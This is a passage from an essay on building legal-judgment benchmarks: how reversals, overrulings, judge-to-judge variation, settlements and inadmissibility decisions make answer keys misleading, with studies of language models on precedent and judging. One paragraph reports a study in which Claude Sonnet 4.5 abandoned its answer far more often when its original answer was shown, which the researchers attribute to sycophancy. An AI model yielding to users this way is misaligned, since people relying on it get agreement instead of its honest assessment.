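A reversal also doesn't always mean that the other side won the case. After the Supreme Court reversed Ernesto Miranda's conviction in *Miranda v. Arizona*, the state retried him without his confession and convicted him again in 1967. A dataset builder who had labeled the case "not guilty" because of the reversal would have been wrong about how it ended.

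**The first ruling** suits a test that gives the model the trial evidence, because it comes from the court that heard the witnesses. But it preserves mistakes that a higher court has already identified.

**Excluding reversed cases** removes fewer errors from the answer key than one might expect. In the example of 1,000 rulings, it removes 10 and keeps every mistake that nobody appealed or that survived an appeal. It probably also makes the test easier by removing contested cases. A test built from Supreme Court cases would lose about three quarters of its items.

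**Keeping both rulings** takes more work but is usually the best choice, provided that each has its own question. The trial question is what the evidence and the law require. The appeal question is whether the first ruling should stand under the relevant standard of review. The builder should also record why the higher court reversed:

- If it relied on new evidence, both labels can be correct, each for the evidence that court had.
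- If it found that the first judge misapplied the law, its ruling should normally replace the first as the label for the legal question. A later case may still overrule it.
- If it found that the trial was unfair, for example because the judge was biased, there is no reliable label for who should have won until a new trial ends.

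## How long does an answer key drawn from precedent stay valid?

A ruling that survives every appeal can still stop being law, because a court may overrule it years later in a different case. On June 23, 2022, the correct answer to "Does the U.S. Constitution let a state ban abortion at ten weeks of pregnancy?" was no, because *Roe v. Wade* (1973) and *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992) protected the choice to have an abortion until the fetus could survive outside the womb. The Supreme Court overruled both the next day in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, and the correct answer became yes. A 2021 test that includes this question and has not been updated now marks the correct answer wrong.

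### How a ruling loses its force

Unlike a reversal, which changes who won a case, an overruling changes only the rule for later cases. "The Court ruled for Roe" will therefore always be true, but "a state may not ban abortion before viability" stopped being true in 2022.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) makes relabeling harder. Under *Chevron* (1984), courts had to accept a federal agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*, so courts now decide for themselves what the statute means, but earlier rulings that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain precedents. The answer key therefore needs new labels for items about the general rule but not for items about those agency actions.

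Legislatures can also override a ruling. In 2007 the Supreme Court held that Lilly Ledbetter had complained too late about unequal pay, and in 2009 Congress changed the deadline. Overriding a ruling is much harder when it interprets the Constitution. The Congressional Research Service counts only five Supreme Court precedents that a constitutional amendment has overturned.

A change in precedent is hardest to date when later cases narrow the precedent without overruling it. *Humphrey's Executor* (1935) allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from being fired without cause. In 1988, the Court remarked that the FTC's powers would now count as partly "executive", which undercut the reasoning of the 1935 ruling, and later cases narrowed it further.

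In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC without giving any of the causes the statute required. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), a federal appeals court found that the government had "no likelihood of success" because *Humphrey's Executor* was still binding precedent. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

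In 2025, then, there was good reason for a model to side with Slaughter if asked what a lower court should do, and to pick Trump if asked to forecast the Supreme Court's decision. The answer now also depends on the agency. On the day it ruled for Trump, the Court upheld similar protections for Federal Reserve governors and left open the status of bodies such as the Tax Court. *A President Unbound*, a law review article, argues that the Court "effectively overruled" other cases too, so lawyers may disagree about which other labels are out of date.

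A search for the word "overruled" will not catch every change. Roll Call's *Supreme Court strikes down campaign coordination limits* (2026) reports that the Court, one day after *Slaughter*, voted 6–3 to strike down limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their candidates. The Court had upheld those limits in 2001, but the new majority reasoned that they "can no longer be justified" under the Court's more recent precedents. An item based on the 2001 ruling is out of date whether or not the Court formally overruled it.

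### How many precedents fall, and how old they are

Counts of overruled Supreme Court decisions differ slightly. The Chicago Daily Law Bulletin's *Roberts Court stare decisis penchant to be tested shortly* (2019) gives 236 through 2016, including 138 constitutional decisions. The National Constitution Center's *A short list of overturned Supreme Court landmark decisions* cites a lower Library of Congress estimate of 232 as of 2020. The Government Publishing Office's *Supreme Court Decisions Overruled by Subsequent Decision* (2014) explains that such lists can disagree because readers sometimes have to infer an overruling from related cases.

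Either number is under 1 percent of the roughly 28,000 decisions that Katz, Bommarito and Blackman used in their forecasting model. The share of outdated labels in a test could be much higher, because test builders favor famous disputes and one overruling can undo many lower-court rulings that applied the old precedent.

The Congressional Research Service list of constitutional cases ends in 2018 and gives the year of each decision in its 141 entries. Half of the overruled decisions had stood for about 20 years or less, and about one in six had stood for more than 50. The shortest-lived was *Robbins v. California*, a 1981 ruling on car searches that lasted 11 months, and the longest-lived was *Kentucky v. Dennison*, which lasted from 1861 to 1987. *Roe* had stood for 49 years, *Chevron* for 40 and *Humphrey's Executor* for 91.

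These ages cover only precedents that were later overruled, so they do not show how long a new ruling is likely to last. The pace of overruling also varies, with 29 overruling decisions on the list from the 1960s and only 8 from 2010 to 2018.

The list's dates also need care. It dates the overruling of *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), which allowed racial segregation, to a 1983 case about a university's tax exemption. But *Brown v. Board of Education* had already held segregated public schools unconstitutional in 1954. A program that copied the list's dates would label school segregation lawful for 29 years too long.

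### Do models know what is still law?

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested five models on 236 pairs of Supreme Court cases, each pairing an overruling decision with the precedent or precedents it overruled. The models received the full text of the overruling decision and answered three kinds of question. They had to name every case it overruled, confirm that it had overruled a given case, and reject the impossible claim that the older case had overruled the newer one.

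| Model (2025) | Name the overruled cases | Confirm the overruling | Reject the impossible claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

Many of the low scores in the middle column come from caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only 3 times, but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. Some of those denials may be defensible, since the Court can be indirect about overruling a precedent. In 1940, for instance, it described one as "worn away by the erosion of time".

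GPT-5 correctly named the overruled cases for 82 percent of overrulings since 1954, 54 percent of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35 percent of earlier ones. The earliest group has only 17 pairs, so its figure is rough. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell much less, from 75 to 65 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models trained mostly on modern legal writing and do worse with older language.

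The models also gave some impossible answers. When asked which case a 1914 decision had overruled, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named *Miles v. Graham*, which was decided in 1925. The Court did repudiate *Miles* in 1939, so the model may have matched a real overruled case to the wrong decision.

The models were given the overruling opinion, so this experiment tests reading. A person who relies on an old case usually doesn't know that a newer one exists. Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) come closer to that situation in *CaseFacts*. They had a language model turn summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases into 6,294 claims in everyday English. Each claim is labeled "supported", "refuted" or "overruled", and 500 are "overruled".

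GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly labeled 68.4 percent of 500 test claims from memory and 65.6 percent with open web search. Always answering "supported" would have scored 56 percent. Putta and colleagues attribute the drop to searches that returned irrelevant cases. But the difference is only 14 claims, which is weak evidence that search lowers accuracy.

The overall score also barely reflects how well a model recognizes overruling. Only 43 of the test claims are labeled "overruled," so a model that never gave that answer could still score 91 percent. The "overruled" labels are also less reliable than the others. Human checkers accepted 44 of the 59 they reviewed, or 75 percent, compared with 92 percent of the "supported" ones. Humans did not check the 457 "overruled" claims in the training set, and at the same failure rate more than 100 of them would be faulty.

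One likely cause is that *CaseFacts* confirmed suspected overrulings by looking for outcomes such as "reversed" or "remanded" in the newer case. Those words describe what happened to the lower court's ruling, and the Court can affirm that ruling while overruling a precedent, as it did in *Michelin Tire v. Wages* (1976) with a precedent from 1872. *CaseFacts* also cannot mark a ruling as overruled when Congress has replaced it, as in Ledbetter's case.

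Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and current ones may do considerably better.

### Dated labels

The builder can give each label a date, such as "correct as of June 1, 2021", and put the same date in the prompt. A model that knows about *Dobbs* can then answer the older question correctly, and the builder doesn't have to discard the item. Before each release, the builder can also run the cases through a citator, a service that lawyers use to see how later courts have treated a ruling.

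Dating an answer does not always settle whether it is valid, because courts and legislatures can change the law for events that have already happened. Until April 2020, Louisiana could convict people of serious crimes on a 10–2 jury vote. The Supreme Court then required unanimity in *Ramos v. Louisiana*, overruling a 1972 case. A year later, in *Edwards v. Vannoy*, the Court refused to extend the new rule to prisoners whose appeals had already ended.

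Suppose Louisiana juries convicted two men by 10–2 votes on the same day in 2016. One man's appeal was still pending when the Court decided *Ramos*, so he could get a new trial, but the other's appeals had ended in 2018, so his conviction stood. To label their cases correctly, a builder needs to know what stage each had reached by the time of *Ramos*, as well as when it began.

In Ledbetter's case, Congress also backdated the 2009 law to the day before the Court ruled against her. A label that marked a similar complaint as too late "as of 2008" was correct when written, but the law later revived such complaints if they were still pending.

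Erosion causes a different problem, because no single day between 1988 and 2026 marks when *Humphrey's Executor* stopped being reliable. The label "binding but in doubt" describes an eroding precedent more accurately than yes or no.

### Was the old label always wrong?

Dates can keep a legal answer key accurate, but they do not settle what to do with a moral one. In 1896, seven justices in *Plessy* upheld a Louisiana law that required separate railway cars for Black and white passengers. A model tested against that ruling at the time would have been marked wrong for agreeing with the only dissenter, Justice John Marshall Harlan. He wrote that "our Constitution is color-blind" and predicted that the ruling would prove as harmful as *Dred Scott*, the 1857 decision that denied citizenship to Black Americans.

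The Court has since said that some of its rulings were wrong from the start. *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from parts of the West Coast. In 2018 the Court called it "gravely wrong the day it was decided". *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) let states make gay sex a crime, and *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) held that *Bowers* "was not correct when it was decided". If so, labels drawn from those rulings were never right about the law, even while lower courts had to follow the rulings.

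Courts overrule other precedents because circumstances have changed. The Court allowed the execution of people with intellectual disabilities in 1989 and forbade it in 2002 because it found that a national consensus against the practice had developed. By that reasoning, the 1989 label could have been legally correct when the Court ruled. It is much harder to believe that these executions were morally acceptable in 1989 and became wrong by 2002 because more legislatures had banned them.

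The later ruling is not always the better one. In 1968 the US Supreme Court allowed Congress to apply federal wage rules to state schools and hospitals. It overruled that decision in 1976, then overruled the 1976 decision in 1985. At least one of those overrulings must have been a mistake, unless the right answer changed twice in 17 years. *Dobbs* reversed the Court's position on abortion rights without ending the moral disagreement about abortion.

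Repudiation of a ruling is some evidence that it was wrong, but the reasons for repudiating it matter more. The case against *Plessy* was as strong in 1896 as in 1954, because segregation degraded people in the same way. The different standards of the time don't excuse the ruling. Harlan made the argument against it then, and so did the New Orleans residents who organized Homer Plessy's challenge.

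A judge whose dissent is later vindicated can still be wrong on other questions, so his opinions can't serve as a new answer key. In the same dissent, Harlan described Chinese people as a race "so different from our own" that the country did not let them become citizens. Three years later he wrote the Court's opinion allowing a Georgia county to close its Black public high school while it kept supporting high schools for white students.

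Some current labels will probably come to look as bad as *Plessy* does today, and the overruling statistics cannot identify them. Many entries on the Congressional Research Service list have little moral content because they concern taxes or which court may hear a lawsuit. The list also omits *Buck v. Bell* (1927), which upheld the forced sterilization of a woman the state called "feeble-minded", because the Court has never expressly overruled it.

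Close votes can give some warning that a precedent may not last. Four of the nine justices dissented in *Bowers* in 1986, which was reason enough not to turn the ruling into the moral label "acceptable", even though nobody could know then that *Lawrence* would overrule it. A check for close votes would have missed *Plessy* and *Buck*, since each had only one dissenter.

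## How much does the outcome depend on which judge hears the case?

A later overruling can make a label wrong, but luck can also affect the label before the case begins, when a clerk assigns the case to a judge. A single judge convicted the real boy behind the Henry Justus mock trial. If another judge would have acquitted him on the same testimony, then whether the three chatbots were marked right or wrong depended on that assignment.

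### Why random assignment isolates the judge

A judge who grants 80 percent of asylum claims may be more generous than one who grants 20 percent, or she may receive stronger claims. Random assignment removes most of this doubt. If a court assigns cases by lottery, then over several hundred cases each judge should get about the same mix of strong and weak claims and of good and bad lawyers. Any large difference in grant rates must then come from the judges.

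Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, applied this reasoning to U.S. immigration courts. Administrators in these courts assign cases to even out the workload, without regard to their merits. There are a few exceptions. For instance, a case that returns to the court usually goes back to the judge who had it before. The study compared judges in the same court who decided claims from the same country between January 2000 and August 2004:

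| Court and applicants | Lowest grant rate | Highest grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% |

Chance cannot explain gaps this large. The two Los Angeles judges decided 117 and 118 Chinese cases, and the court's average grant rate in such cases was 36 percent. If all its judges had been equally likely to grant a case, about 19 in 20 judges with that many cases would have had grant rates between 27 and 45 percent.

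These extremes were not isolated. Of about 74 judges in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, 32 percent had overall grant rates more than 50 percent above or below their own court's average. Cities also differed widely. Chinese applicants won 7 percent of the time in Atlanta and 76 percent in Orlando. The comparison between cities is weaker evidence about judges, because applicants are not randomly assigned to cities.

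The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse (TRAC), a research center at Syracuse University, published more recent figures in *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), which covers six years of decisions through September 2024. In San Francisco, one judge denied 1.3 percent of asylum claims and another denied 91.6 percent. These rates are not adjusted for applicants' nationality, and TRAC cautions that they also reflect the types of cases a judge hears and whether the applicants are in detention.

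An asylum applicant's chances depend on the year as well as the judge. According to the Washington Examiner's *Asylum denial rates reach all-time high under Trump* (2026), which cites TRAC, judges denied 94 percent of the claims they decided in June 2026, up from 50 percent in June 2024. The decline in successful claims began under President Biden, but the judges have changed too. The Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum* reports that more than 200 judges resigned or lost their jobs in 2025 and early 2026, and that Trump removed judges with high grant rates.

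### Criminal sentences

Criminal judges differ less than asylum judges, at least by the usual measure. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) compared federal judges with similar caseloads. In 1986 and 1987, the average prison sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17 percent, or 4.9 months. After federal guidelines narrowed judges' choices, the gap fell to about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005, and *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) found that the differences between judges then doubled.

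Averages can hide much larger disagreements about individual defendants. In a 1974 study, Partridge and Eldridge sent identical case files to 50 federal judges in and around New York. For one man convicted of extortion, the harshest sentence was 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, and the most lenient was three years and no fine. If an answer key listed 20 years as the correct sentence for that man, the answer would mostly reflect which judge sentenced him.

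### The hungry judges

*Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), the best-known study of chance in court, examined 1,112 parole rulings by eight Israeli judges. It did not have random assignment. The judges ruled for about 65 percent of prisoners at the start of each session. That rate fell almost to zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after a food break. Many readers concluded that hunger or fatigue leads judges to deny parole.

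But Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) found that the order of the cases was not random. The parole board tried to finish all the prisoners from one prison before taking a break, and usually heard prisoners without a lawyer last. Prisoners without lawyers won about 15 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with lawyers, so some of the decline occurred because they were heard last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained after they accounted for whether prisoners had lawyers.

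Glöckner (2016) offered another explanation. Rulings in a prisoner's favor took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would produce a similar pattern without being hungry. The original study is therefore poor evidence for a hunger effect of the size it reported. A smaller effect is still possible, and it would mean the same judge can decide the same case differently at different times of day.

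### Why equal grant rates can hide disagreement

Differences in grant rates don't show how often judges would disagree about the same case. Fischman (2014) examines this problem in *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication*. Usually only one judge decides each case, so nobody knows how the others would have ruled. Two judges who each grant half of their cases might agree about every case, or one might grant exactly the cases the other would deny.

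If one judge grants 70 percent of cases and another grants 30 percent of a similar mix, they must disagree about at least 40 percent of the cases and could disagree about all of them. A study that finds no difference in grant rates has not shown that the judges are consistent, because they may grant different cases.

Partridge and Eldridge avoided this problem by sending the same file to many judges. But judges may take less care when nobody will go to prison as a result.

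### The highest score a test allows

Disagreement between judges limits how well any model can do on a test built from their rulings. Let *p* be the share of a court's judges who would grant a particular case. If the court picks the judge at random and the model doesn't know which one, "granted" will match the label with probability *p*, and "denied" with probability 1 − *p*. The model can do no better than choose the likelier answer, so

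highest expected accuracy = average of max(*p*, 1 − *p*) over all cases

If seven in ten judges would convict Justus, even the best possible predictor has only a 70 percent chance of matching the label in his case.

Now take a court with two judges who hear equal numbers of cases, one granting 70 percent and the other 30 percent. Suppose they disagree as little as those rates allow. Out of every 100 cases:

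- both would grant 30, and the model can get all 30 right
- both would deny 30, and the model can again get all 30 right
- they would disagree about 40, and the model can expect to get 20 right

The ceiling is 80 percent, and it would be lower if the judges disagreed more often. If their answers were unrelated, they would disagree on 58 percent of cases and the ceiling would be 71 percent.

For a larger court whose judges have equal caseloads, a builder can estimate a limit from the grant rates alone:

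ceiling ≤ 1 − average distance between each judge's grant rate and the median rate

If five judges grant 10, 30, 40, 50 and 90 percent of cases, their median grant rate is 40 percent. Their rates differ from it by an average of 20 points, so the ceiling is again at most 80 percent. For the two Miami judges who granted 5 and 88 percent of Colombian claims, the ceiling would be about 58 percent, only slightly better than the 50 percent expected from a coin flip.

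A model that scores 78 percent on a test with a ceiling of 80 percent could gain at most two points by using the facts better. If the builder doesn't report the ceiling, readers may blame all its errors, about a fifth of the cases, on flaws in the model.

### Scores above the ceiling

A model can exceed this limit if it has or can infer the judge's identity. In the example with two judges, a program given only the judge's name could answer "granted" for the first judge and "denied" for the second, and it would be right 70 percent of the time.

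*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) describes a 2020 study by Medvedeva, Vols and Wieling in which a model predicted the outcomes of real cases at the European Court of Human Rights with 65 percent accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. Removing the names may not hide who is deciding, because the city, the date and the way a judge writes the facts can also reveal the judge's identity.

Zambrano also describes research by Barale, Rovatsos and Bhuta on asylum decisions, in which the judge's identity and the hearing date predicted outcomes better than the legal grounds of the claim. The model's F1 score was 89.8 percent on the full data and 93.8 percent on a subset containing only six judges, three who granted most claims and three who granted few or none. The higher score came from choosing judges whose habits were easy to learn and did not require a better understanding of asylum law.

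### Models trained on a single judge

Zambrano's study tests whether learning one judge's habits helps. It covers 18,937 rulings by French appeals courts on where a child should live after the parents separate. French law gives judges few fixed rules for this decision. Using judges' names to analyze or predict their rulings is a crime in France, so Zambrano replaced the names with dictionary words such as "Orillon".

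The language model Llama 3.3 70B first extracted facts such as what each parent had asked for and whether there was a history of abuse. Simpler programs then used these facts to predict whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained 13 specialist models, each on the rulings of one presiding judge, and a general model on the rulings of all the other judges.

The abstract compares a best F1 of 92.85 percent for the specialists with 82.63 percent for the general model, which exaggerates the benefit of knowing the judge. The higher figure comes from the model for Orillon, which made three mistakes on 63 rulings, while the lower one comes from a different algorithm tested on 2,376 rulings by other judges. In a second run, Orillon's model scored 86.54 percent, lower than the general model's 88.59 percent on the same judge's rulings.

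Comparing both kinds of model on the same judge's rulings is fairer. The specialist scored higher for all 13 judges with one algorithm, and for 9 of them with each of the other two. On average, the specialists scored about 3 to 6 points higher, depending on the algorithm, which is notable because the general model had trained on far more rulings.

Even this lead may not come entirely from differences between the judges. Most of them sat in different cities, so a specialist could also have learned about local families and lawyers. Two of the judges sat in Lyon, so comparing their models gives a rough check. With the algorithm that favored specialists most consistently, each Lyon judge's own model predicted that judge's rulings better than the other's model did, by 10 points for one judge and 3 for the other. But a model trained on a judge in Caen predicted one of the Lyon judges slightly better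 than that judge's own model did.

The specialists may also have had an advantage in cases involving siblings. Each child counts as a separate ruling, and judges usually keep siblings together. If one child was in a specialist's training data and a sibling was in its test data, the specialist had already been trained on a ruling that was probably the same. The general model didn't have this advantage, because it wasn't trained on that judge's cases.

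### Do models vary less than judges?

A language model can also give different answers to the same case. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 model configurations as judges in 15 appeals that had divided courts in the United States, England and Ireland. Most of the configurations were models from 2025 with different reasoning settings. When the models got only the facts and the legal question, they gave their most common answer between 71 and 97 percent of the time.

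At 97 percent, two runs of the same model would disagree about at most 6 percent of cases, far less often than the asylum judges do. Two runs of the weakest model, at 71 percent, could disagree about as many as 41 percent, so that model may be no more consistent with itself than two judges who grant asylum in 70 percent and 30 percent of cases are with each other.

The experiment also measured how much a good advocate matters. Four models, three of which also served as judges, wrote arguments for each side, and the researchers paired them and assigned sides at random. The stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the judging model, compared with about half if the quality of the arguments made no difference. The strongest advocate won between 63 and just over 90 percent of the time against the weakest.

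A judge should listen to good arguments, so some of this movement is desirable. Changes caused by the order of the arguments are harder to defend. Swapping which side came first changed 11 percent of outcomes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most stable model, and 58 percent for GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, the least stable.

A model that resists persuasion isn't necessarily a good judge. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5-nano was among the models that the stronger advocate moved least. But when it read an argument for only one side, it changed its original answer about four times in five. It apparently couldn't tell which of two competing arguments was better, so its choice between them was close to random.

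Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a different weakness. After reading an argument against its original answer, it changed its answer 11 percent of the time if the prompt left out the original and 55 percent of the time if the prompt included it. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user.

It is not clear whether human judges would do better. Suttle and Lillis didn't give the same arguments to senior judges, though they call for that comparison. They asked two law graduates which of two arguments for the same side was more persuasive, and the graduates agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs. Newer models may be steadier than the ones in the study.

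Models look much more consistent when the law gives a clear answer, as GPT-5 did in Posner and Saran's accident case. The appeals in this experiment were hard by design, so its results are weak evidence about routine cases.

### Consistency is not correctness

If two judges disagree and the case has only one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Two judges who disagree on 40 percent of their cases must therefore be wrong in at least 20 percent on average, even if they are right whenever they agree. An answer key made from their rulings would have at least 20 percent of its labels wrong. If the law permits either answer in some of these cases, as H. L. A. Hart thought it sometimes does, there may be fewer errors, but the label still depends on which judge happened to hear the case.

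Disagreement between judges doesn't show which of them is wrong. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high grant rate may be deciding fairly while many of the other judges are too strict. In that case, averaging the judges' answers would not correct the answer key, because the average would also be too strict.

Judges can also become more consistent without becoming more accurate, for example if a government removes the generous ones. When judges deny 94 percent of claims, two judges picked at random can disagree about at most about 11 percent of them. When they denied half, the limit was 50 percent. A program could therefore score very high against an answer key from June 2026, and one that always answered "denied" would score 94 percent. A change in the mix of claims may explain some of the increase in denials, though it is hard to believe that genuine refugees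 became so much rarer in two years.

In his response to *Refugee Roulette*, immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic remedies and argued that people sometimes have to live with inconsistency, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*. The recent firings make his warning more convincing, because pressure on judges to rule alike can easily become pressure to rule for the government.

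Replacing many judges with one model would raise a similar problem. If the model wrongly rejected a certain kind of asylum claim, every applicant with that claim would lose. Human judges would grant some of those claims and reject others, which is unfair to the applicants who lose, but the differences between their rulings could alert people to the mistake.

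## When does an outcome say little about who was right?

A court can end a case without deciding who was right. Lilly Ledbetter's unequal-pay claim against her employer, Goodyear, failed in the U.S. Supreme Court because she had complained too late. A jury had already found that Goodyear paid her less because she was a woman, and the Court did not hold that the jury was wrong. An answer key that lists "defendant won" is accurate about the outcome, but it marks a model wrong for concluding from the facts, as the jury did, that Goodyear discriminated.

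### Endings that leave the merits undecided

| How the case ended | Likely label | What a reader may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant missed a deadline | Defendant wins | The defendant did nothing wrong |
| The claimant lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue | Defendant wins | The disputed action was lawful |
| A human rights court found the complaint inadmissible | No violation | The state respected the applicant's rights |
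| The defendant never responded and lost by default | Claimant wins | The claim was true |
| The parties settled | Dismissed or withdrawn | The claim was weak |
| The defendant pleaded guilty to a lesser charge | Guilty of the lesser charge | That charge fits the facts best |
| A higher court refused to hear an appeal | Appeal rejected | The higher court agreed with the ruling |
| The defendant had immunity | Defendant wins | The defendant acted lawfully |
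| Appeals judges found an error but thought it harmless | Affirmed | The trial judge made no mistake |

When a test asks a model to name the charge, a plea bargain can make the official answer differ from what the defendant did. Suppose a man threatens a shopkeeper with a knife and takes the cash. The prosecutor fears that the shopkeeper won't testify, so she lets the man plead guilty to theft. A model that reads about the knife and answers "robbery" is marked wrong, even though it described the crime correctly.

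Immunity can end a lawsuit without the court deciding even whether the defendant broke the law. An American police officer, for example, can defeat a lawsuit if no earlier ruling had clearly established that conduct like theirs was illegal.

The same can happen when the wrong party sues. Stiglitz discusses *NRC v. Texas* (2025), in which a lower court had thrown out a decision by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Supreme Court reversed because the challenger had no right to judicial review under the relevant statute. Justices Alito and Thomas would have considered the merits and ruled against the agency. A model that found the agency's decision unlawful would be marked wrong, although the majority did not decide that question.

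### What happens to complaints in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026) gives the fate of the 38,573 applications that its judges disposed of that year:

| Ending | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inadmissible | 28,589 | 74.1% |
| Judgment | 7,011 | 18.2% |
| Settlement between the applicant and the state | 1,074 | 2.8% |
| Unilateral declaration by the state | 174 | under 0.5% |
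| Struck out for other reasons | 1,725 | 4.5% |

Another 8,300 applications never reached a judge, mostly because they did not meet the formal requirements. In a unilateral declaration, the state acknowledges a violation and offers a remedy. The Court can then close the case even if the applicant objects. A program that labeled every case without a judgment "no violation" would mislabel the cases closed after such a declaration.

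The European Court of Human Rights' *Statistics 1/1-31/10/2026* (2026) shows that 13.7 percent of the applications decided in the first ten months of 2026 ended in a judgment. The share was the same at that point in 2025 and rose by the end of the year, so the full-year figure for 2026 may also be higher.

The 7,011 applications in the table produced only 914 judgments because the Court joins similar applications. Of these judgments, 816 found at least one violation, according to the Council of Europe's *The European Court of Human Rights publishes its annual report*. More than four in five of the applications decided that year never got a judgment, so someone who read only the judgments would wrongly think that applicants win about nine times in ten.

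Test builders mainly see the judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Single judges decided 27,488 applications in 2025. According to *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*, single judges decide most inadmissible cases, and these decisions do not appear in the Court's public database. By 2020 the Court had decided about a million applications, only around 50,000 of them by judgment (ECHR Blog, *ECHR Facts and Figures 1959-2020*, 2021). The dataset introduced in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) contains 16,794 English-language cases up to December 2025. That is less than 2 percent of the million, although the comparison is rough because one judgment can cover many applications.

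Inadmissible cases that reach a dataset can make its labels wrong. *Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English*, the 2019 study of Strasbourg cases, had 3,549 "non-violation" cases in its training set. Namazov and colleagues checked them and counted only 652 in which the Court had considered the complaint and found no violation. Of the rest, 2,612 were inadmissible and some were violations that the study's keyword search had missed.

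The inadmissible cases were also easy to recognize, because almost all of their facts sections opened with the same standard sentence about the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In admissible cases, that information sits in an earlier section that the dataset left out, so the paragraph numbers in the facts also start higher. In the test set, 631 of the 1,024 "non-violation" cases were inadmissible. A model could get about 60 percent of the "non-violation" labels right by spotting the opening sentence alone.

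Some of these labels are justified, however. The Convention lets the Court reject a complaint as "manifestly ill-founded", which requires at least a brief look at its substance. "No violation" is a fair summary of such a decision, but not of one that rejects an application for arriving late. A dataset builder who keeps inadmissible cases therefore needs to record why the Court rejected each one.

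Namazov and colleagues exclude inadmissible cases, as LexGLUE does. That leaves their dataset with 15,221 violations and 1,573 non-violations, so always answering "violation" would be right 91 percent of the time. They used equal numbers of each in their own experiments.

### Why clear cases tend to settle

Courts filter out some disputes, and the parties settle many more. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) argued that the disputes that go to trial are not a random sample. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee) explains how Priest and Klein's model works.

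Imagine all accident disputes on a line, ordered by how careless the defendant was. The law sets a cutoff on this line, and the claimant wins every case beyond it. Both sides know where the cutoff is, but each can only estimate where their own case lies, and their errors follow a bell curve. Each side uses its estimate to work out the claimant's chance of winning. The case goes to trial if

P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J

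where P₁ is the claimant's estimate of that chance, P₂ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the sum at stake.

Suppose the claimant wants $100,000, a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 in total and a settlement $10,000. They go to trial only if the claimant's estimate is more than 20 percentage points above the defendant's. Now compare two cases in which the sides disagree equally about the facts:

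- **A close case.** The claimant places it exactly at the cutoff, which gives a 50 percent chance of winning. The defendant places it one standard deviation lower, which gives 16 percent. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial.
- **A weak case.** The claimant places it two standard deviations below the cutoff and the defendant places it three below. Their estimates are about 2 percent and 0.1 percent. The gap is only 2 points, so they settle, presumably for very little.

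A very strong claim settles for the same reason, but for close to the full amount. The disputes that go to trial are therefore mostly those near the cutoff. If the two sides have equal stakes and predict outcomes well enough, claimants will win about half of the trials, regardless of how many of the original disputes had merit.

The evidence supports the general claim about selection much better than the prediction of a 50 percent win rate. Klerman and Lee report that nearly all studies of tried cases find a different rate. Priest and Klein had assumed that about 99 percent of American cases settle, because only 1 percent reached trial. But judges end many cases on motions before trial, and the settlement rate is closer to two thirds. In many other countries it is 20 percent or lower. The model may still hold outside the United States, since Chang and Hubbard found "strongly suggestive evidence"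 for it in about half a million Taiwanese cases.

The cases that go to trial aren't always the close ones. In one study of medical malpractice, experts reviewed the files of both settled and tried claims. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10 percent of the time, and the others 23 percent, possibly because doctors often know whether they made a mistake, and those who did prefer to settle. An answer key made from malpractice verdicts would then contain too few cases of real medical error, and a model that learned from it would be too quick to side with doctors.

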